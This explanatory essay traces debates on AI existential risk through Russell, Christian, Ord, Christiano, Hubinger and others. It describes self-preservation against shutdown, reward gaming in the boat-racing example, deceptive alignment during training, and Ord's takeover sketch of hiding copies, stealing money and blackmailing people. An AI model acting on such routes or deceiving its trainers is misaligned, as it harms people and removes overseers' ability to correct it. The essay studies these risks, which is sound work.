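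Russell described what looks like a more serious problem, in which Robbie is certain from the start that Harriet values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents, but their true value to her is 12 cents. However long he watches her, he can never learn this. He gradually becomes sure that the answer is 25 cents, and then he has no reason to ask permission or let her switch him off. This is the problem the book began with, a machine with a fixed objective that is wrong. Russell's solution was that the machine should never rule out any possible preference in advance. He admitted that this is hard, since people may care about things that no designer thought to list, such as the colour of the sky. He knew of no working example of a machine that could do it.

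### Russell and his critics

Russell gave a chapter to people who thought the danger was imaginary or not worth discussing, and wrote that he had yet to see a reasonable objection. Some of their arguments were easy to answer, though the critics he named had better ones. He quoted, without naming them, several well-known AI researchers who had argued that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, or that nobody feels the need to prove that horses are safe.

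Oren Etzioni, of the Allen Institute for AI, attributed the worry to fear of the unknown, like that of the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Russell answered that Alan Turing, Wiener, Good and Marvin Minsky were qualified to discuss AI. He also looked into a *Popular Science* article's claim that AI researchers knew better than Bill Gates. All four researchers it relied on had said in their interviews that the long-term safety of AI was an important issue. This rebuts the charge of ignorance, though the well-informed people who share the worry could still be wrong.

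Etzioni also complained that gloomy predictions left out benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Russell replied that safety protects the benefits, and pointed to the nuclear industry, which shrank after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Since 1990, new plants have opened at about a tenth of the earlier rate. This is a good argument for safety research, but he went too far in adding that there would be no benefits at all unless the risks were dealt with, because AI could prevent many medical errors before any catastrophe.

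Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Facebook, saw no reason for machines to have an instinct for self-preservation unless somebody built one in. Steven Pinker, the cognitive scientist, thought that people who feared AI were projecting the psychology of alpha males onto it. Russell's example of the coffee robot addresses both objections, because the robot protects itself without any instinct or ambition. LeCun could still have questioned whether engineers will build machines that pursue fixed goals so single-mindedly and understand their own off-switches.

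Pinker also objected that a machine clever enough to rewire human brains would not be stupid enough to wreak havoc through an elementary misunderstanding. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar point. Russell replied that the machine might understand that people are upset but have no reason to care, because their feelings are not part of its objective. Pinker could not easily deny this, because he had written that goals are "extraneous" to intelligence.

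Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a version of this objection that is harder to answer. She argued that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgement, and that these would restrain a generally intelligent machine. Her essay appeared in *The New York Times* on 31 October 2019, three weeks after Russell's book, so the book could not reply to it. David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, made much the same complaint in *Nature*, where he struggled to see any intelligence in Russell's example of a machine that suffocates everyone while treating the oceans.

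Russell's distinction between understanding and caring shows that such a machine is possible in principle. Mitchell's claim is about how general intelligence could arise in practice, which a thought experiment can't settle, and she didn't prove it either. Intelligent people hold very different values, some of them dreadful, though machines might still need to absorb human values to become generally intelligent. Russell partly agreed with this criticism. He granted that ignoring obvious human displeasure seems stupid, and explained that people notice it because they care about one another's preferences and know that they don't fully know them. He wanted to build both traits into machines, so the disagreement is largely about whether the traits would appear on their own.

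Mitchell also doubted that a machine could match the generality and flexibility of human intelligence without losing the speed and precision of a computer. Russell comes closest to addressing this doubt in *Human Compatible* when he replies to Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell answered that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans but have gained little from it. This defeats Kelly's argument, because a species can be at the mercy of another without being worse at everything. It doesn't address the trade-off Mitchell suggested, for which there was little evidence either way.

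Russell's best reply was to Pinker's claim that sounding the alarm is unhelpful because advanced societies have a culture of safety that will deal with any serious risk. A culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could go wrong. Relying on it while telling those people to keep quiet, Russell argued, is like saying that nobody should call an ambulance after an accident because someone will call one.

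Russell was less convincing on timing. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell asked whether we would wait if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. But in that example everyone knows that the asteroid is coming, while the sceptics disputed that superintelligence was. He also noted that NASA is working on ways to deflect asteroids even though it knows of none that poses a significant risk in the next century. That comparison is fairer, and it supports a modest research programme.

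Dihal, who ran a project at Cambridge on stories about AI, accepted much of this but objected to the emphasis. She praised the book's clarity but thought too many people were writing about superintelligence and too few about more pressing problems, such as unjust algorithms. Russell had ended his chapter by quoting Alexander's remark that both sides seemed to want a couple of bright people to start on the problem. Dihal agreed that a few brilliant people should think about it, and stressed "a few". Russell's replies are good reasons for someone to work on the problem, but they don't show how many people should, or what else those people might have done. Dihal gave no estimate for her claim that superintelligence is a much smaller danger than global warming or world war.

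The economist Robin Hanson, who took the prospect of superhuman machines seriously, criticized the book on other grounds. Russell had dismissed computer copies of human brains as "obviously a bad idea", because nobody would understand how they worked. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that such copies would basically be human minds in robot bodies, so Russell's argument would also count against letting humans exist. He also rejected Russell's view that machines must not be loyal to their owners alone. Russell worried about owners who care nothing for anyone else, a problem the off-switch game doesn't address because it has only one human in it.

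### What *The Alignment Problem* added

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* came out in October 2020. Russell had written as a scientist proposing a solution, while Christian, a writer and programmer, based his book on interviews with many of the people trying to make machine-learning systems do what their designers want. Its three parts are called "Prophecy", "Agency" and "Normativity".

"Prophecy" is about systems that classify and predict. Christian follows neural networks from the Perceptron, a machine from the 1950s, to AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. He also describes how the ProPublica journalist Julia Angwin investigated COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Her findings led to wide criticism of its accuracy and its bias against black defendants. This part also explains that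 engineers can inspect a system's inputs and outputs but often can't tell how it got from one to the other, so they may not know where it is going wrong.

"Agency" is about systems that act. Christian explains reinforcement learning alongside the psychology that inspired it, from the behaviourists' experiments with rewards to later work on dopamine. He writes at length about curiosity, because a system guided only by rewards may never find them if they are rare. He admires DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero as examples of an automated curriculum. A program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so the games get harder as it improves.

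"Normativity" is about machines learning from people, by imitating them or inferring what they want, and includes the inverse reinforcement learning that Russell's proposal relies on. Christian connects this work to an old dispute in ethics. Suppose the best thing you could do is accept a task and finish it, but you know you would give up halfway and leave everyone worse off. Possibilists say you should accept because you could finish, while actualists say you should decline because you wouldn't. A machine that imitates an expert has the same problem, since it may copy a bold opening move and then lack the skill to follow it through. Christian also discusses effective altruism and existential risk, including the work of William MacAskill and of Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* had come out earlier that year.

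By putting biased courtroom programs and a future superintelligence with the wrong goal under one title, Christian claimed that both problems have the same cause, which is that people fail to get what they actually want into a machine. In an example that falls between the two, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points went with winning. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and collect points forever, and it never finished the race.

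Like the boat, COMPAS is in one respect a small-scale case of the Midas problem, because a measurable substitute took the place of what people cared about. Nobody can observe every crime, so its makers had to use records of arrests or convictions, which also depend on where the police look. A program that predicts those records well may still predict crime badly, just as the boat scored well and raced badly.

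But the argument over COMPAS was also about what fairness means. ProPublica objected that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were much more likely than white ones to have been labelled high risk. The company behind the program answered that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. Both statements can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
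|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk | 80 | 20 |
| Reoffenders among those labelled high risk | 48 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high risk | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The label means the same thing in both groups, but an innocent person in group A is more than six times as likely to receive it. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect predictor can both keep the label's meaning the same and label innocent people at the same rate in each group. The problem comes from conflicting human aims rather than a failure to communicate them, so even a machine that understood everyone's wishes perfectly would have to disappoint somebody.

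Other cases of bias occur because a program does its task badly. A face-recognition program trained mostly on photographs of white people makes more mistakes with everyone else because its training data had too few examples of them, and better data will improve it. This differs from the danger Bostrom and Russell feared, which grows as machines become more capable.

Christian's claim therefore holds for the choice of objective but not for what makes a wrong objective catastrophic. COMPAS doesn't plan, seek resources or resist being switched off. A journalist could expose its faults, and courts could stop using it. The argument for human extinction also needs Bostrom's later steps, about instrumental goals and escape from control. Evidence about biased classifiers doesn't support those steps, so someone could accept all of Christian's reporting on bias and still think existential risk far-fetched.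 The common name did make the danger easier for general readers to understand, because they could start from failures that had already happened. Slate Star Codex observed that Russell's book follows a similar order, starting with systems that optimise one easily described quantity and then arguing that superintelligent ones would have the same problem.

### Who read the books

*The Guardian*, *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* all reviewed *Human Compatible*. Naughton, in *Computer Says Go*, introduced it to readers of the *Literary Review* by asking what would happen if we succeeded in building superintelligent machines. In *Times Higher Education*, Gilbey (2019) called it a key contribution to the coming debate, and Dihal wrote about it in *Physics Today*. The book was also longlisted for the *Financial Times* and McKinsey business book award in August 2019,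 two months before it went on sale, so the longlisting is not evidence of how many people bought it.

Reviewers disagreed about how well *Human Compatible* suited general readers. Dihal thought that people without a degree in AI could follow it. James McConnachie of *The Times* found the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical parts too easy. Alexander could imagine his mother nodding along to it. He meant this as praise, because he had found *Superintelligence* "unabashedly" weird.

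Specialists read it as well, though much of the content was familiar to them. Rohin Shah devoted a bonus issue of his *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest for people who work on AI safety, to the book and summarized several papers behind it. Alexander thought the book mattered partly because its existence proved that a leading computer scientist considered the subject worth a book.

Russell reached a much broader public than readers of AI books in December 2021, when he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series on national radio. One of his four lectures was about autonomous weapons and another was about work, so listeners heard about existential risk alongside more familiar worries. The invitation shows that the BBC regarded him as an authority, but not how many listeners he persuaded.

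*The Alignment Problem* also had good reviews, including one in *Nature* by Virginia Dignum, a specialist in AI ethics, which suggests that it appealed to people outside the existential-risk community. In June 2021 Ezra Klein interviewed Christian on his *New York Times* podcast and called the book the best he had read on the key technical and moral questions of AI. In November it appeared in *Fast Company* among five books that had inspired Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, that year. Nadella was an unusually important reader because Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019, but the list doesn't show that the book changed any of his decisions. The book received a science-writing award from the American National Academies in 2022. In 2024, after ChatGPT had made AI a daily news story, *The New York Times* put it first in a list of the five best books on the subject.

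## How did The Precipice reach its estimate of one in ten?

Russell and Christian explained how a machine could come to work against people, but neither argument depends on a particular probability. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), published in March between their two books, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. AI whose goals conflict with ours accounted for more than half of that risk, at about one in ten.

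Ord is a philosopher who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and helped start effective altruism. His early work was on global health and poverty, and he founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge part of their income to charity. By his own account, he was slow to turn to the distant future because it seemed abstract next to present suffering.

### What Ord was counting

Like Bostrom, Ord counted any permanent destruction of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, including an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. A war that killed billions would not count if the survivors could rebuild. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) pointed out that such recoverable disasters are probably far more likely than the ones Ord was estimating.

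On this definition, the catastrophe happens when humanity loses its potential, which may be long before anyone dies. Ord gave the example of an asteroid in an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. The critical moment is the last one at which people could still have launched a mission to deflect it. With AI, it is the moment when people lose control of their future. Ord said that he was "not claiming that AI is an extinction risk", and that a hostile system might keep humans alive because they would be the most interesting thing within its reach. His one in ten therefore includes outcomes in which people survive. The headline of an article by Steven Stern, *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), nevertheless presented Ord's total as a chance of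 extinction.

An essay in The New York Review of Books traced part of the moral case for preventing such a catastrophe to the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the last 1% of deaths would also prevent every future generation from existing. Ord shared this concern, and in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom* he said the vast future at stake inspired him to study the risks.

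Toby Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that effective altruists often discussed existential risk in a "mathsy" way, multiplying minute probabilities by enormous numbers of future lives. He did not want the case to rest on that alone. He thought most people could see that it would be bad to lose everything they value, including the traditions that earlier generations had struggled to protect. His estimate of total existential risk, one in six, is also high enough to make the case less dependent on future generations.

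### The table of risks

Ord gave these best guesses for the next hundred years:

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
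| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

Ord's estimates of the natural risks have the firmest basis, because humanity has survived those risks for about 2,000 centuries. If they had carried even a 1% chance of extinction per century, the odds of lasting this long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 1 in 540 million, so the risk per century must be much smaller. There is no such record for engineered pandemics or advanced AI, so Ord's figures for those are judgements. He gave numbers anyway because a phrase like "a grave risk" could mean anything from 1% to 99%.

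The separate risks do not simply add up to the total. Adding them gives 19%, but this counts twice any future in which two of the catastrophes would have occurred. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is found by multiplying the chances of escaping each one:

1 − (0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999²) ≈ 17.8%

The combined risk is about 1 in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's one in six. The risks may not be independent, since hostility between great powers could make several of them worse at once. More overlap would lower the total, though never below the 10% from AI alone. Without AI, the same calculation gives 8.7%, or about 1 in 11, so AI accounts for roughly half of the book's total estimate.

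Ord warned that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that means a range of about 3% to 30%, which would put the total between 12% and 36% even if his other estimates were exactly right. Michael Aird, a researcher who admired the book, found this margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), he also noted that the scope of "unaligned AI" is unclear. Ord wrote mainly about a system that seizes power, but he also mentioned the dangers of gradually handing decisions over to machines and of deliberately misusing powerful AI. The table has no separate line for either, so a reader can't tell whether the one in ten includes them.

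The total also takes into account that people will act to reduce the danger. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he would put the total at about one in three if humanity kept mostly ignoring these risks. He compared our situation to Russian roulette with two bullets, one of which we will probably remove.

### Where the one in ten came from

Ord broke the AI estimate into two parts in the same interview:

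P(catastrophe) = P(AI surpasses humans) × P(control then fails) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

For the first part, Ord relied largely on AI researchers. In a 2016 survey, they gave, on average, a 50% chance that by 2061 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Ord's hundred years run to about 2120, so the survey would support a figure above 50%. Raising the first part to 75% and leaving the other unchanged would raise his overall estimate from 10% to 15%.

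The second part rests on an analogy and an argument. Humans control the future of chimpanzees because we have greater mental abilities, so a machine with greater abilities than ours might control our future. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from the book published in Nautilus, Ord applied Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals to reinforcement learning, then a leading technique. He argued that human values are too complex to write into a system's rewards by hand, and that nobody could yet infer them fully from behaviour.

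Ord also described how such a system might take over without robots. It could hide thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, hijack millions more, steal money through them, and bribe or blackmail people into acting for it. Criminals have done all of this except hide copies of themselves. The system might then gain control of the world by improving its own intelligence, inventing weapons or manipulating national leaders. In the fuller text of these pages, which a reader copied into the online post *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, Ord acknowledged that this last stage is more speculative. He pointed out that Hitler and Stalin had risen from nothing to enormous power by persuading others to fight for them. However, other powerful states were able to oppose them both.

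None of this yields 20% in particular. Ord chose the figure because the people trying to align AI found it extremely difficult and weren't very hopeful, so he could not see why anyone would be much more than 80% sure of success. But people who expect a problem to be hard are more likely to choose to work on it, so their pessimism is weaker evidence than it seems. The typical researcher in the 2016 survey put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome at 5%, and using that instead of Ord's 20% gives 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%. Joseph Carlsmith divided the question into six steps in 2021 and arrived at about 5% by 2070.

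Ord told his interviewers that a lower estimate of 2% was not unreasonable and would call for much the same action as 10%. He also thought a reasonable person could put the chance of losing control, once AI surpasses us, anywhere between 5% and 95%. Multiplying that range by his 50% chance that AI surpasses us gives an overall risk of 2.5% to 47.5%.

Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, objected that people would be causing an AI catastrophe themselves without wanting to, so the more obvious the danger became, the less likely anyone would be to switch the system on. Ord replied that governments had built nuclear arsenals knowing full well what the weapons could do. He expected the evidence about AI to remain uncertain, with some developers putting the risk at 50% and others at 2%, and he expected the developers who thought the risk was small to go ahead.

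Koehler also noticed that Ord's estimates were highest for the least familiar dangers. Ord agreed that the connection was strong, because a long record lets us rule out a high risk. He said a sceptic demands proof before moving from a probability near zero, whereas he started from what seemed realistic and adjusted it as evidence came in. Koehler replied that this could make us worry most about whatever we understand least. Ord granted that there must be some positive reason for concern, and for AI his reasons were the analogy with human intelligence and the arguments about reward. He also conceded that a little new evidence could change the figures for poorly understood risks the most.

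### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asked a much larger group about these risks. The 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The other 80 were experts, some on AI or another particular danger and some on existential risk in general. From June to October they made forecasts alone and then in teams, with prizes for persuasive reasoning. A correct forecast of human extinction could never be rewarded, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

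The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. After months of argument, the two groups' estimates were little closer.

Ord's 10% is more than three times the AI experts' figure and about 26 times the superforecasters'. Part of the gap is due to differences in the questions. The tournament's extinction forecasts exclude a future in which people survive under the control of machines, and their deadline was about twenty years earlier than Ord's. How much of the gap these differences explain is unknown.

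There are reasons to be wary of both groups. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events a few months or years away, and their skill may not carry over to forecasts about 2100. The experts were not a random sample. 42% had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many of them probably knew Ord's arguments already.

By 2025 the institute could score some of the short-term questions, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust low estimates of the chance that machines will soon surpass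 people, which is the first part of Ord's calculation, but it is almost no evidence about whether people would then lose control. The institute also found no clear link between participants' short-term accuracy and how much long-term risk they expected.

### Thorstad's objection

In a series of blog posts called *Exaggerating the Risks*, David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argued that the evidence Ord offered on climate change and engineered pandemics did not support estimates as high as Ord's. In the paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad accepted for the sake of argument that the risk is high, and claimed that this makes reducing it less valuable than people like Ord suppose.

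Suppose the risk is one in six in every century, and that each century humanity survives is equally valuable. Humanity would then survive another five centuries on average. If we eliminated only this century's risk, the average would rise to six. At a risk of one in a hundred per century, it would rise from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, because a higher risk gives us more to remove now but also means that whatever we save will probably be lost soon afterwards.

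The title of Ord's book compares the present to a narrow path along a cliff, which he thought humanity would either get past or fall from within a few centuries. If the risk drops to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, eliminating this century's risk adds about 1,667 centuries on average, compared with one if the risk stays constant. Thorstad argued that the enormous value of doing so depends on this drop being both steep and soon, and he found the usual reasons for expecting it unconvincing. The book's claim that risk will keep rising unless humanity becomes wiser isn't a reason to expect the drop, because humanity may not become wiser.

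This objection does not affect the estimate of one in ten. It also has little force against someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe for the sake of people alive today. But it weakens the argument that existential risk should come before nearly everything else because of the trillions of people who might live later.

### Ord's reassessment

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reviewed his four largest named risks. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction. He gave no new numbers, explaining that the old ones were rounded and none had moved far.

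Ord's account of AI had changed more than his estimate. The systems he had worried about in 2020 were game-playing agents that learned to defeat an opponent and had no information about human values. The leading systems in 2024 were language models, trained on an enormous amount of human writing about how people behave and how others judge them. He said the difficulty was now "about making them care", since they already had the information. He also thought their abilities might level off near those of the humans who had written the text, unless someone found a new training method.

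In 2020 Ord had said he would be much less worried if advanced AI turned out not to act as an agent and no one was able or willing to make it into one. The first condition had largely been met by 2024, but he expected people to succeed in building powerful agents from language models. He was also alarmed that Microsoft and Google were racing each other to release products, and encouraged by governments' new interest in regulation. These developments could plausibly have roughly cancelled out. Still, it is hard for ordinary events to contradict an estimate that can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

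### A book about catastrophe in a pandemic

*The Precipice* came out in Britain on 5 March 2020 and in the United States on 24 March, as Covid-19 was spreading through both countries. An extract about pandemics was the most read article on *The Guardian*'s American site on the day of the launch, according to Wiblin and colleagues. The timing brought Ord readers, but many were drawn by the chapter on disease. In a passage Nerlich quotes, *The Guardian* introduced him in April as one of "a tiny number of academics" who assess existential risks, and listed artificial superintelligence alongside supervolcanoes and microbes.

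Reviewers also read the book in the light of the pandemic. Sparrow, in *Defending the far future*, an essay for the *Australian Book Review*, called it a strange time to be reading about risk, and thought the experience had shown how badly people reason about it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Precipice* praised it as engaging and well grounded in evidence. The Future of Life Institute introduced its podcast interview with Ord, *The Precipice* (2020), by calling the book "a new cornerstone text". The praise came less than a month after publication, from an organisation that already shared his concerns. *The New Yorker* reached a wider readership that November with Corinne Purtill's profile, *How Close Is Humanity to the Edge?*

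Ord advised the British Prime Minister's office before the book appeared, and in 2021 he co-wrote a policy paper on extreme risks. That September, Prime Minister Boris Johnson quoted *The Precipice* in a speech about climate change at the United Nations. Stern reported that the Australian politician Andrew Leigh cited the book's one-in-six estimate in a 2023 speech in Melbourne.

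## How did specialists change the argument?

Toby Ord's account of an AI takeover, like Bostrom's, centred on a single system. By the time he published it in 2020, several researchers who shared his concern doubted that a takeover would happen that way. Between 2018 and 2021 they criticised the old argument and wrote new ones, most of which don't involve a single system suddenly becoming more capable than the rest of the world.

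### Doubts inside the community

Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Bostrom and Ord at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave a talk in 2018 called *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* He set out his doubts at length in a 2020 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He mentioned in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online discussion with readers, that he had recorded the interview about a year before its release. He wanted the field to keep growing, and thought work on AI was among the best ways to improve the long-run future. But donors had spent millions of dollars, and many people had changed careers, because of arguments that he thought had received too little scrutiny.

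The classic thought experiments about AI risk start with a machine that is already highly intelligent and ask what goal to give it. Garfinkel objected that engineers who train a neural network shape its skills and goals together, so a badly wrong goal would often become apparent while the system was still weak enough to correct. He also doubted that anyone can reliably steer a change as large as advanced AI ahead of time, since it is hard to think what a well-meaning person at the start of the agricultural or industrial revolution could have done that would predictably help people today.

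The old arguments may still hold as claims about what could happen and fail only as forecasts. Garfinkel also warned that if the community had taken years to notice the flaws in those arguments, it might be no better at judging the ones that replaced them.

Eric Drexler, an engineer at the same institute, questioned whether anyone needed to build a single all-purpose agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described advanced AI as many services, each of which does a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stops. Together the services could do everything a superintelligent agent could, including the research that improves them, but none would need lasting goals of its own. People could still misuse them. The proposal's main weakness is commercial, because someone who wants AI to run a business may prefer one system that plans and acts by itself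 to a hundred that need coordinating.

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski, who also worked at the institute and credited Garfinkel with many of his ideas, tried to trace how the arguments had changed. He found that the case in *Superintelligence* relied on a sudden jump in one system's abilities. The jump explains how one machine could gain a decisive lead and why people could not solve alignment by trial and error. It also makes the treacherous turn plausible, because if abilities grew gradually, weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people first and get caught.

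Some researchers no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities but still thought alignment was the problem. In their version, the danger depends on the gap in ability between machines and people, regardless of how many machines there are or how evenly matched they are with each other. Others had moved to dangers that do not involve misalignment, such as deliberate misuse, war between great powers, or competition that slowly erodes human values. Adamczewski noted that the newer arguments were mostly less detailed than the old one, and thought the dangers unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale.

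Rohin Shah, whose newsletter covered the post, gave two reasons why people might not fix a misaligned system early on, even if progress is gradual. A fault can be obvious and still hard to fix, and people may keep using a system that is "aligned enough" for the moment. He still expected them to cope in the end, but admitted that this was mostly general faith in humanity and that nobody had a good account of how they would do it.

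Richard Ngo, another researcher in the field, had noticed the same variety of arguments at a Future of Life Institute conference. His *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) lists at least six serious arguments, any of which a person could accept while rejecting the rest. Having several arguments could be reassuring, since the case doesn't depend on any one of them, but people who keep a conclusion while changing their reasons may be attached to the conclusion. Ngo considered three explanations for the shift and thought that two of them would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. The third, harmless explanation was that only the emphasis had changed, because readers had misunderstood the early authors or those authors had overemphasized some of their beliefs.

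### Losing control gradually

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote the best-known replacement for the scenario in which a powerful, malicious machine takes its makers by surprise. He called that scenario a stereotype and described in two parts what he thought was more likely if people failed to solve alignment.

The first part begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A company can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can count the votes, but it can't learn in the same way how to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. Similarly, it is easier for police to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and for an adviser to raise a client's wealth on paper than the client's real control over resources. Machine learning widens this gap because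 it can test vast numbers of strategies against whatever people measure.

In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", everyone benefits at first from machines that pursue measurable goals. Then the measures drift away from what they were meant to track. Companies profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police make people feel safe by hiding their failures. People notice and fix the measures, but the fixes become too complicated for them, so they hand that work to machines too. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Most people may never agree that things have gone wrong, since many of them really are getting richer.

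The second part is about systems that seek influence. Training tries out huge numbers of possible programs and keeps those that score well. A program that seeks influence for its own purposes will also score well, because it needs good scores to be kept and used. Christiano did not know how often training would find such programs. He thought it might be often because, as Bostrom had argued, influence is useful for many different goals. However, training changes a program in small steps, and might settle on roughly the right goal before the program is clever enough to gain anything by pretending.

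If influence-seeking systems survive training, rewarding them for seeming honest only teaches them to seem honest. They behave well while they depend on people. Then some shock, perhaps a war or a large cyberattack, sets off a chain of failures from which society could not recover, and the systems no longer have a reason to cooperate. The change might also be quieter, with generals giving an order and finding that the automated army ignores it.

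Christiano's story still includes a treacherous turn, but it happens across an economy instead of being hidden in one laboratory. The story also ends much more violently than some readers thought. When Vox described it as a story about human irrelevance and persuasive machines, Carl Shulman, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, complained that the article had missed the robot armies. Christiano agreed that the article had misread the second part and that his own wording was partly to blame, because by "influence" he had meant things like control of the military. He expected a robot takeover to follow the slow decline, perhaps within about a year.

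Critics found the first part harder to believe than the second. The post *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* offered three objections to treating it as likely enough to worry about, but called none of them decisive. Shulman thought the halfway state was unstable, because people who still had fairly well-aligned machines would use them to align others and undo the damage, while people who had lost that ability would soon lose everything else. Wei Dai, another commenter, worried that one vivid story would make readers forget the many other ways things could go wrong.

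Christiano expected people to solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he estimated the loss from failure at 10% to 20% of the future's expected value. He also compared advanced AI to a workforce of 100 billion employees, arguing that once people have delegated that much work, they can't easily take it back, because almost everyone doing the work would prefer that they didn't.

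### Goals that come from training

The second part of Christiano's account drew on an idea that others were developing at the same time. In Stuart Russell's Midas problem, people give a machine the wrong objective. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors asked what happens if people choose the right objective but the machine learns a different one.

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, noted that nobody writes a neural network's rules by hand. A learning algorithm searches for settings that score well. This makes the algorithm an optimiser, but the network it produces usually isn't one. A network that recognises cats, for example, has a purpose without pursuing a goal. But the search might find a network that itself compares options and picks the one that best serves some objective. Hubinger and colleagues called the learning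 algorithm the base optimiser and this kind of network a mesa-optimiser. Inner alignment was their name for the task of matching the mesa-optimiser's objective to the base optimiser's.

Suppose engineers train a delivery robot in buildings where the loading bay is always the brightest room. "Go to the loading bay" and "go to the brightest room" earn the same score, so training doesn't favour either one. In a new building where the canteen is brighter, a robot that learned the second goal will use the skill it acquired in training to take its parcels to the canteen, whereas a less skilful robot would just get lost.

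In the worst case, which Hubinger and colleagues called deceptive alignment, a network has a different goal from its trainers and behaves perfectly during training so that they won't alter it. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn without the sudden jump in ability, and it suggests how a dangerous goal could arise even though nobody chose it. Christiano even said that problems of this kind are the only reason to worry about AI killing everyone.

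All this was theoretical, and in 2019 no one could point to a clear example of a deceptive optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues were asking under what circumstances training would produce an optimiser at all. Their argument also assumes that a network has an objective definite enough to be wrong, but a real network might have only a collection of learned behaviours.

### Many systems and many owners

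Inner alignment still concerns one machine and the people who train it. Andrew Critch of Berkeley and David Krueger of Montreal thought this was too narrow. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), they sorted the problem by how many people or groups give instructions and how many AI systems carry them out. The simplest case has one of each, and the hardest has many, with owners who want different things and systems that react to one another.

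Making each AI system obey its operator would not by itself prevent disasters caused by several systems interacting. Suppose two rival states each have a command system that obeys perfectly. Because each system can respond to an attack in seconds, neither government dares to wait for a general's approval, and a false alarm starts a war that neither wanted.

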